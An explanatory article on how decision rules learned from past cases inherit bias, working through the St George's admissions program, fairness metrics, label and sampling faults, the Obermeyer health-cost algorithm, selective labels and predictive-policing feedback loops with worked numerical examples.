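# Bias inherited from training data: how it arises, how explanation methods detect it, and what they cannot prove

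## Learned decision rules and the biases they can copy

A learned decision rule, usually called a model, is a function that a computer derives from records of past cases and then applies to new people. It takes recorded facts about a person and returns a score or a decision. Lenders, employers and courts use such rules, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) also lists immigration detention, child maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility as uses. Because the rule is derived from past cases, it can copy unfairness in those cases without anyone intending it.

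### The admissions program at St George's

An early and unusually well documented case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and an admissions assessor, began writing a program in the 1970s to do the first screening of applications, in which assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on paper. He wanted to save labour and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that he analysed how staff made their choices, wrote a program to match, and kept modifying it until by 1979 its gradings had a 90 to 95% correlation with those of the selection panel. By 1982 the computer was doing all of the initial selection.

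The national application form had no question about race, so the program sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" by surname and place of birth. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, happened to see an administrator processing forms and asked for a small experiment. Lower scores were better. Collier (2020) recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that an applicant entered as male and Caucasian scored 19, which meant an interview, while the same applicant entered as female and non-Caucasian scored 37, which meant rejection. When Franglen came into the room and Collier said the program was illegal, Franglen replied that it "used to be worse".

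Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote the next day to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. In February 1988 the commission found that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. According to IEEE Spectrum, the inquiry found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three on average for their sex. These add up to 18 points, the difference between Collier's two readings. Lowry and Macpherson estimate that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Roughly 70% of interviewees received an offer, so if those 60 would have received offers at the same rate, they lost about 42 offers a year because of the scoring. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

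According to the editorial, the program reproduced the selectors' existing bias and added none of its own. The 1979 trial raised no alarm because the school judged the program by how closely it agreed with the panel, so a program that copied the panel's prejudice would pass.

### How a rule comes out of past cases

Franglen fitted his rule by hand. A learning algorithm does much the same job automatically, starting from a training sample, which is simply the set of past cases. Each case has features (the recorded facts, such as exam grades or place of birth) and a label (the recorded outcome, such as whether the panel offered an interview). The algorithm searches a large family of candidate rules for the one whose outputs come closest to the labels on average. In symbols, for n cases with features x₁ to xₙ and labels y₁ to yₙ, it looks for the rule f that minimises

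(1/n) × [ J(f(x₁), y₁) + … + J(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

where J, the loss, is a number for how bad each miss is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the average is then just the share of cases that the rule gets wrong. Another common choice is the squared difference between a score and the label, with a threshold applied afterwards to turn the score into a decision.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give the best possible rule when all errors count equally: for each combination of features, predict a positive outcome if more than half of the people with those features have one, and a negative outcome otherwise. Such a rule can widen the gap between groups in the decisions it imitates. Suppose a panel interviewed 60% of the men with certain grades and 40% of the women with the same grades. A rule that interviews all of these men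 and none of these women disagrees with the panel in 40% of cases, and no rule that uses only grades and sex can do better. Yet it increases the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. A rule that returns a score would preserve the 20-point gap until somebody set a threshold.

Because training averages error over the whole sample, a group that makes up 5% of the sample gets only 5% of the weight. A rule can be wrong about every member of that group and still be right for the other 95% of the sample.

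### Three faults that go by the name of bias

"Biased data" may mean that the sample does not represent the population, that the labels do not match the truth, or that the data accurately record an unequal society. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate the first two with a hypothetical example. An engineer's smile detector misses too many women's smiles because it was trained on too few images of women. She collects more, and the errors fall. Her co-worker trains a model on human assessors' ratings to predict which job candidates are suitable, and it rates few women as suitable. He already has plenty of records of women, and collecting more does not help because the assessors' ratings are a poor measure of actual qualification and the new ratings contain the same error.

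Unrepresentative samples are easy to find. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures widely used to train image classifiers. About 45% of the pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on them did worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even a perfectly random sample doesn't fully solve the problem, because it will contain few examples from a small minority and the rule will be less reliable for that group.

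Wrong labels are harder to see, because the label is usually the only available measure of the truth. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of predicting crime by people awaiting trial, where the label is often re-arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data even if its members offend no more than others. Whether the St George's labels were wrong depends on what they are taken to represent. They correctly recorded what the panel decided, but not who deserved an interview, and the errors more often disadvantaged women and ethnic minorities. This kind of uneven error is called label bias.

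Historical bias, the remaining case, would persist even with perfect sampling and perfect measurement. In 2018 women held 5% of the chief executive posts in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match that figure, but Google changed its results to show more women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as the dependence of some relevant variable on a sensitive characteristic when in principle there should be no such dependence. Applying this definition requires a judgment about which dependences should exist, and neither statistics alone nor more data can settle that. Someone who regards the recorded differences between groups as legitimate will find no historical bias in data that others consider biased.

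### Dependence and unequal outcomes

The faults described above are in the data. How the finished rule uses a sensitive attribute is a separate question. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. A rule has direct dependence on the attribute if its output changes when only that attribute is changed. Collier's experiment tested for this, but he changed sex and ethnicity together, so his two readings alone were not enough to determine how much of the 18 points was due to each.

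A decision rule can depend directly on race without this showing in a school's overall intake. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, and St George's had a better record on race than most London schools. This comparison is weak evidence either way, since Lowry and Macpherson note that a school's share of minority students means little without the share among its applicants, and nobody could obtain that figure at the time. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) later followed 6,901 people who had applied to study medicine in 1990, across all 28 British medical schools, and compared offers and acceptances by ethnic group.

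A rule can also have indirect dependence, in which its output varies with the sensitive attribute because it uses proxies, which are features that can predict the attribute. The standard example is redlining, which *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates with a company that refuses service to areas with certain postcodes. The company need not record ethnicity. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) shows the same effect in an equation. Past decisions follow the formula β₀ − x₁ − z, where β₀ is a constant, x₁ a legitimate feature and z the sensitive attribute. If the analyst deletes z and fits the rule again, the result is β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂, where x₂ is a feature that played no part in the original decisions and its weight r grows with the strength of its link to z. Changing z would no longer change the output, so a test like Collier's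 would find no bias, even though the rule would still penalize much the same people.

Unequal outcomes are a third matter, and they can arise even when no decision-maker treats the groups differently. In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, were more likely than women to get in. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a software library for measuring such gaps, reports that when researchers examined 85 departments separately, they found bias against women in four and against men in six. Women had tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into.

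If a rule ignores sex and still accepts men and women at different rates, something else it uses must differ between men and women. At Berkeley, that was the choice of department. Whether this choice was a proxy for sex or a good reason for the different rates depends on why women applied where they did and why some departments had so few places. The admission figures do not show either, so they do not establish that Berkeley's admissions were fair.

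### Rates and gaps

Measuring unequal outcomes requires a few simple fractions. Suppose an invented medical school has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Suppose also that we know, as we usually would not, which applicants are qualified, meaning that they would complete the course. Being qualified is the positive label and an interview is the favourable decision.

| | Group A | Group B |
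|---|---|---|
| Qualified, interviewed | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified, rejected | 12 | 16 |
| Unqualified, interviewed | 12 | 6 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 28 | 54 |
| Selection rate (interviewed ÷ all applicants) | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% |
| True positive rate (qualified and interviewed ÷ all qualified) | 48/60 = 80% | 24/40 = 60% |
| False positive rate (unqualified and interviewed ÷ all unqualified) | 12/40 = 30% | 6/60 = 10% |
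| False discovery rate (unqualified and interviewed ÷ all interviewed) | 12/60 = 20% | 6/30 = 20% |

The demographic parity difference is the gap in selection rates, here 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates, here 80 − 60 = 20 points. A qualified applicant from group B is therefore twice as likely to miss an interview as a qualified applicant from group A (40% versus 20%). Checking only the applicants called for interview would not reveal this disparity, because one in five of them is unqualified in both groups. Overall accuracy would not reveal it either, because the rule is slightly more accurate for group B, where it is right about 78 of the 100 applicants, compared with 76 of the 100 in group A.

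Part of the gap in selection rates arises because 60% of one group is qualified, compared with 40% of the other. When these shares, called base rates, differ, no rule that selects anybody can make all four measures equal across the groups.

Either gap measure can be zero when decisions are unfair. The demographic parity difference ignores who is qualified. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully among applicants from one and carelessly among those from the other. The difference is zero, yet the second group acquires a record of poor performance that the company caused. The equal opportunity difference takes account of qualification, but only as the labels record it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which set out the criterion, counts it as an advantage that a rule whose predictions always match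 the labels will satisfy it. That is an advantage when the labels are sound, but if they are the past choices of a prejudiced panel, a perfect copy of the panel also has a true positive rate of 100% in every group and an equal opportunity difference of zero. Franglen's program would have had the same result if it had matched the selectors in every case.

In lending and criminal justice, "positive" often means the bad outcome, such as default or re-arrest, in which case a false positive is a person wrongly refused, whereas in the table it is a person wrongly let through. The numbers also describe a rule, and only indirectly the people subject to it. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people, and that one has to examine the organisation that uses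 them. For instance, the interview rates in the table don't show what the interviewers do next.

### Models that people can read, and explanations of those they cannot

None of these rates shows why a rule treats two groups differently. That requires finding out what the rule depends on, which can be done in two broad ways. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read the rule directly. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a points system, in which each characteristic adds a whole number to the total. A post-hoc explanation describes a model's behaviour using a separate method after training, usually because the model is too complicated to read. Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one person's decision, as when Collier saw how sex and ethnicity changed one applicant's score. A global explanation concerns the rule over a whole population,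 like the commission's finding that a non-European name cost 15 points. The St George's program was itself a points system, and a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and, by Collier's account, saw nothing wrong. Some years later, internal reviewers noticed that name and place of birth carried weight, and Franglen assured them that the effect on selection would be marginal.

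## How faults in the training sample reach the rule

A learning algorithm minimises its average error on the training sample, and this calculation does not distinguish faults in the sample from facts about people. If copying a fault lowers the average error, the best-fitting rule copies it. The type of fault determines how large it must be to change the rule and whom the change harms.

### A small group counts for little in the average

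In an invented sample of 950 people from group A and 50 from group B, test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. People in group A are qualified if they score at least 60, and people in group B, who had less coaching for the test, are qualified if they score at least 50. The rule may use only the score, so it needs a single pass mark. A pass mark of 60 wrongly rejects the five people in group B who score between 50 and 60 and makes no other mistakes. A pass mark of 50 would make no mistakes in group B but would wrongly accept 95 people from group A. Training to minimise errors therefore produces a pass mark of 60. This rule classifies 99.5% of the sample correctly, but it rejects one in five of the qualified people in group B (5 of 25) and none of those in group A.

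When every error counts the same, the fit sets the pass mark at exactly 60, because lowering it by one point would add 9.5 errors in group A and remove only half an error in group B. The best pass mark would stay at 60 as long as group B made up less than half of the sample.

A rule that used group membership could apply a different pass mark to each group and make no errors here. But the training sample has only 50 people from which to estimate group B's pass mark. If half of a group is qualified, the qualified share in a random sample typically differs from the true share by about 1.6 percentage points with 950 people and about 7 with 50.

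### Missing cases and wrong labels

In the pass mark example every label was correct. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses what happens when one group's positive cases are missing from the sample or wrongly labelled negative. Its model has an advantaged group A, whose data are sound, and a disadvantaged group B, whose data can have two faults. Under-representation bias means that each positive case stays in the sample only with probability β. Labelling bias means that each positive case is relabelled negative with probability ν (nu). Each group has its own best possible rule, but a person's true label still differs from that rule's answer with probability η (eta), whatever the person's features, because the recorded features do not fully determine the label.

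Blum and Stangl illustrate the first fault with η = 1/3 and β = 1/3. Suppose group B has 1,800 people and the best rule would accept half of them. Two-thirds of the 900 it would accept are truly positive, and so are one-third of the 900 it would reject. The table shows how each fault changes these numbers.

| Group B | Should be accepted: positive | Should be accepted: negative | Should be rejected: positive | Should be rejected: negative |
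|---|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Two-thirds of positives missing | 200 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| One-third of positives labelled negative | 400 | 500 | 200 | 700 |

With two-thirds of the positives missing, negatives outnumber positives by 300 to 200 even among the people whom the rule should accept, so accepting them all produces 300 errors and rejecting them all produces 200. The best-fitting rule therefore rejects everyone in group B. On the faulty sample, it makes 300 errors in 1,200 cases (25%), compared with 400 (33%) for the right rule. In the true population, it misclassifies 900 of the 1,800 people, while the right rule misclassifies 600. An analyst who set aside part of the sample to test the two rules would choose the worse one, because the test cases have the same fault as the training cases.

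The point at which the rule flips from accepting to rejecting follows from the same counts. If a share β of the 600 positives remains, they lose their majority when 600β < 300, so the rule flips once more than half of them are missing. If instead a share ν of them carries the wrong label, 600(1 − ν) positives face 300 + 600ν negatives, and the rule flips when

600(1 − ν) < 300 + 600ν, which means ν > 1/4.

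It takes half as many wrong labels as deletions to cancel the positives' lead, because each wrong label takes a case away from the positives and adds one to the negatives. The positives start with a lead of 300, so cancelling it takes 300 deletions or 150 wrong labels.

In general, the rule flips when β < η/(1 − η), or when ν > (1 − 2η)/(2 − 2η). The better the features predict the outcome, the more bias it takes to flip the rule. When the best rule errs in 10% of cases, 89% of the positives must be missing, or 44% must be mislabelled, before it flips. When the best rule errs in 40% of cases, a third missing or a sixth mislabelled is enough. When the best rule never errs, missing positives do no harm in a large enough sample, because no negatives share the features of the positives that remain.

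A yes-or-no rule does not change as long as the fault in the sample stays below the threshold. If a tenth of group B's positives carry the wrong label, with η = 1/3, the best-fitting rule is still the right one. But if the rule returns a score, the score for people in the acceptance region starts to fall with the first missing positive. It falls from 67% to 40% when two-thirds of the positives are missing, and by less when fewer are.

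### What an equal opportunity constraint can repair

Blum and Stangl's main result is that an analyst can often recover the right rule from the faulty sample without first correcting it. The analyst still minimises error, but only among rules that accept the same share of recorded positives in both groups (an equal opportunity difference of zero).

The right rule still meets this condition after two-thirds of group B's positives are removed from the sample. It accepts 600 of the 900 positives in the true population and 200 of the 300 that remain, both the same share as in group A. A rule that rejects all of group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so under the constraint it must reject all of group A's positives too. Suppose group A also has 1,800 people. Rejecting everybody then makes 900 errors in group A and 300 in group B, or 1,200 in all, whereas the right rule makes 600 and 400,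 or 1,000. Without the constraint, the best fit would apply the right rule to group A and reject all of group B, making only 900 apparent errors.

Since the sound data from group A are what make rejecting everybody expensive, group A has to be large enough. When the only fault is missing positives, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

where r is group B's share of the population. With η and β both at 1/3, the condition holds as long as group B makes up less than three-quarters of the population. Blum and Stangl also prove a version for samples with both faults, in which some of group B's negatives may be missing as well. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, the constraint recovers the right rule from any amount of either fault short of losing every positive or every negative.

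Other remedies work in fewer cases in this model. A demographic parity constraint, which requires equal selection rates, can fail even when the best rule never errs. If half of group B's positives are missing, the best rule accepts a third of the group B sample and half of the group A sample, so the constraint excludes it. Equalised odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, works when positives are missing but not when labels are wrong, because each positive mislabelled as negative counts as a false positive when the best rule accepts it. Reweighting the sample so that positives have the same weight in both groups works when only one of these faults is present but can fail when both are.

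The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the groups have equal base rates, that the best rule is equally accurate for both, and that the sample is so large that chance has no effect. Blum and Stangl defend equal base rates for some settings, such as offences that two groups commit about equally often but for which police arrest one group far more often. The assumption that the bias affects group B's positives at random, whatever their features, is harder to defend. Suppose instead that a panel overlooks only strong candidates, so that 400 of the 600 positives in the acceptance region are not recorded as positives, while all 300 outside it are. The right rule now accepts 200 of the 500 recorded positives in group B, or 40%, against 67% in group A. It therefore violates the constraint, and collecting more data from the same panel won't help.

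The same assumption explains why equal opportunity can be a remedy here, even though a rule that perfectly copies a prejudiced panel's decisions also satisfies it. The model contains only errors that fall at random among people with identical features, and a rule cannot copy those the way it can copy prejudice that follows the recorded features.

### A label that measures something else

Accurate labels can still mislead if they record something other than what the decision is about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The extra care is meant for patients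 with complex health needs, but the label in the training sample was each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

Outside researchers rarely see more of a commercial system than its outputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later medical records. Their sample came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically for the program, and doctors considered whether to enroll those above the 55th. The researchers compared the health and costs of Black and White patients with the same score.

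At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure. But costs barely differed. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the algorithm predicted cost, its label, about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, however, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and bias in the care itself. A sicker Black patient and a healthier White patient could therefore cost the same and receive the same score.

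To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models the same way, with race left out, changing only the label. The results below are for the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk in data held back from training.

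| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This experiment is the best evidence that the label caused the disparity, because the patients, the features and the training method all stayed the same. It also shows a tradeoff: a health system that switches from predicting cost to predicting illness finds more of the illness but less of the spending. The 26.7% and the 46.5% are not directly comparable, because the swap used patients' actual illnesses, which a working model has to predict. The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. It depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less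 often may have unrecorded illnesses, in which case the true disparity is larger.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions had corrected little of the bias in the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores.

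Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the algorithm was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They warn that an audit may approve an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen what to predict. In this case, an auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found very little wrong.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

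The health algorithm did not use race, but it used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and past costs, and past costs already reflected unequal access to care. Removing a sensitive attribute such as race does not change the labels, so a model can still reduce its error by using any other feature that helps predict them.

Bias can remain, and even grow, after group membership is deleted from the training data. In an invented example, a panel accepted 70% of applicants from group A and 30% of equally good applicants from group B. The two groups are the same size, and so are the town's two districts, but group B makes up 80% of North and 20% of South. The analyst deletes group membership and keeps the district. The panel accepted 38% of applicants in North (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70%) and 62% in South, so the best-fitting rule rejects everyone from North and accepts everyone from South.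 That rule accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points, compared with 40 in the panel's decisions.

If group membership had been left in, the rule would have accepted everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Deleting it reduced the inequality, but the rule is still more unequal than the panel it imitates. It also rejects the fifth of group A who live in North, although the panel treated them no worse than group A members in South. Using the district reduces the rule's errors from 50% to 38%, but only because district is correlated with group membership.

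Deleting the district too will not help if other features carry the same information, and several features can together predict a person's group better than any one of them. If three features each match the group 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote matches it about 90% of the time. Some proxies are also features that a decision-maker has good reason to use. Kusner and Loftus give the example of parole in a 2020 Nature article, which Stoyanovich and Wood include in the university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A parole algorithm might leave out ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in past policing. The analyst then has to choose between removing nearly everything and keeping biased data.

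Deleting the sensitive attribute can create unfairness. In the pass mark example, a rule that used each person's group would have made no errors. Group B was harmed because the rule had to use one pass mark for everybody. Without the sensitive attribute, an analyst also cannot check an equal opportunity constraint or measure any gap between the groups.

Software that omits race can still use location, which is a strong proxy for race in a segregated city. Companies nevertheless present this omission as a safeguard. PredPol, whose software uses location to predict where crimes will happen, has said that it "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations found with other systems because its algorithm uses no race data, according to The Markup (2021).

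### Outcomes known only for some people

A lender that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan. Repayment is therefore a selective label, meaning one that exists only for people whom an earlier decision let through or singled out. If the earlier decision-maker relied on information missing from the records, the people with labels differ from everyone else in ways the algorithm cannot adjust for.

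Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that this can reverse a medical prediction. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Confirming it requires an invasive test, in which a doctor passes a catheter into the arteries, and only some patients have one. The models they examined predicted the disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the disease show clearly on an ECG, but others may not show at all. A patient whose ECG looks normal will usually have the invasive test only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood result, worries the doctor.

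Suppose, for example, that doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs. Among patients with normal ECGs, they test 90% of those with the disease, who have alarming symptoms, and 10% of those without it.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000, of whom 50 diseased (5%) | 1,000, of whom 200 diseased (20%) |
| Tested | 140, of whom 45 diseased (32%) | 900, of whom 180 diseased (20%) |
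| Not tested | 860, of whom 5 diseased (0.6%) | 100, of whom 20 diseased (20%) |

Among tested patients, a normal ECG is associated with a higher risk than an abnormal one, and a model trained on them will learn this pattern. The model will be right about tested patients, but for untested patients, the people it might help, it will wrongly rank a normal ECG as riskier than an abnormal one.

Schubert and colleagues looked for this reversal in emergency department records, with 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between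 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterised patients. They did worse than guessing, scoring between 0.381 and 0.478, when used to predict heart attacks, deaths and other major cardiac events within 30 days among untested patients.

Nobody knows which untested patients had the disease, so these scores are for different outcomes, and that difference may explain some of the drop. It cannot easily explain all of it, because models trained on types of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709 for the same 30-day events in the untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. In simulations, the reversal appeared only when testing was selective and many cases showed no sign that the model could detect. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones prevented the reversal only when the weights included the information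 that doctors had used and the model lacked.

The study did not compare demographic groups. But if doctors are slower to test members of one group, the labels will be selective to a different degree in each group, and so the resulting errors will differ.

Selective labels can also hide unfairness from someone trying to measure it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal opportunity difference is always zero when calculated only from accepted people, because the true positive rate among them is 100% in both groups. At the invented medical school described earlier, the true difference was 20 percentage points. But if the school learns who is qualified only by interviewing them, it will know of only the 48 qualified applicants from group A and 24 from group B whom it interviewed, and will find no difference.

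### When decisions produce the next training sample

A decision-maker who retrains a rule on the outcomes of its own decisions repeats the selection each time, and a small initial error can grow. Predictive policing is the standard example. PredPol's algorithm, adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks, temporarily raises the predicted crime rate near each recorded crime. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that this model suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere, so an earthquake leaves a record wherever it happens. Many crimes, however, are recorded only if an officer is there to discover them.

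Suppose an officer on patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Police divide the first month's visits equally between the districts, and each later month's visits in proportion to the crimes recorded the month before. After the first month, B has 1.1 times as many records as A, which matches the ratio of the discovery rates. In the second month B also gets 1.1 times as many visits, so it has 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as many records. The ratio keeps growing by a factor of 1.1 every month.

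| After month | Records in B for each record in A | B's share of the next month's patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 54.8% |
| 12 | 3.14 | 75.8% |
| 24 | 9.85 | 90.8% |
| 48 | 97.0 | 99.0% |

B's true share of crime is 52.4% throughout. If the two districts had equal crime rates, the ratio would never change, whatever it was at the start. A police force that began with 60% of its visits in B would find 60% of its recorded crime there every month and would take this as confirmation that its allocation was right.

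*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for records that accumulate over time. It models the records as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to go, put it back, and add another ball of that colour if they discover a crime. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the police end up spending all their time in the district with 11%. With equal rates, the long-run division of their time is random, and the odds depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If there was one of each colour, every division is equally likely, so the police can't learn from the records that the crime rates are equal.

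Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from Oakland, California. Estimates of actual drug use in the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents implied that one should get 56.7% of the patrols, but the urn model eventually sent it 100%. Including crimes that residents report weakens the effect, because those records do not depend on where the police are. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper puts that area's share at about 60%, much closer to 56.7%. But this assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation based on Bogotá in which districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of their actual crime rate.

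Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records of discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit each district. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police spend 90% of their time in the first and find 90 crimes there and 10 in the second. The analyst drops 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's, leaving nine from each. In their simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm close to the true rates. They again assumed that an officer's chance of discovering a crime reflects how much crime there is.

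The racial consequences depend on where the records are already concentrated. Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records and, according to The Markup, found that it would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Lum's summary of the study, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG, 2016), describes this as a way for software to amplify bias already in the criminal justice system. Semsar and colleagues describe a Los Angeles field trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. That trial did not examine patrols after long use, when a feedback loop would show.

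Semsar and colleagues tested whether hot spot policing, the older practice of sending officers to areas where recorded crime is dense, was any better than PredPol's method. They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under both, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. The feedback loop appeared under both methods. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's method amplified bias faster and might do worse in the long run, but in five settings the gap in police presence changed fastest under a hot spot method that used only the last month's records. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. The simulation treated the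 crimes in police records as all the crime there was, so it could measure the bias that feedback adds but not the bias already in the records.

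## Checking the data and the outcomes before explaining the model

Explanation methods describe how a trained model uses its features. They cannot show that the labels were wrong or that the training sample left people out, so an examiner first checks how many people from each group are in the sample, who or what produced the labels, and how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute. The examiner then compares the model's decisions across groups before asking what the model depends on.

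### Which faults do the most harm

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, deliberately damaged training samples to find out which faults make a model unfair. They used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training sample, and in others they flipped some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test samples untouched and never gave the models the sensitive attribute as a feature.

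The table shows the equal opportunity difference on the test samples, averaged over ten runs. A value of 0.08 means a gap of 8 percentage points in true positive rates. The last column shows how well the other features predict group membership, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
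|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income: women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult income: unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas reoffending: African-Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime rates: non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables employment: non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
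| German credit: people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays: women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images: dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

In the Adult data, from the 1994 US census, the model predicts who earns more than $50,000. Removing 80% of the women barely changed the gap, from 0.08 to 0.09, although women then made up less than a tenth of the training sample. Flipping the labels of 20% of the high-earning women raised the gap to 0.21. Removing every woman also raised it to 0.21, so in these data keeping a fifth of the women was enough to prevent most of that increase. Across the eight comparisons, removing the whole group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two, while flipping all of the group's positive labels did so in six.

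Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise under-representation in training samples, though they warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They also report that in six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it. That evidence is weaker, because in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation.

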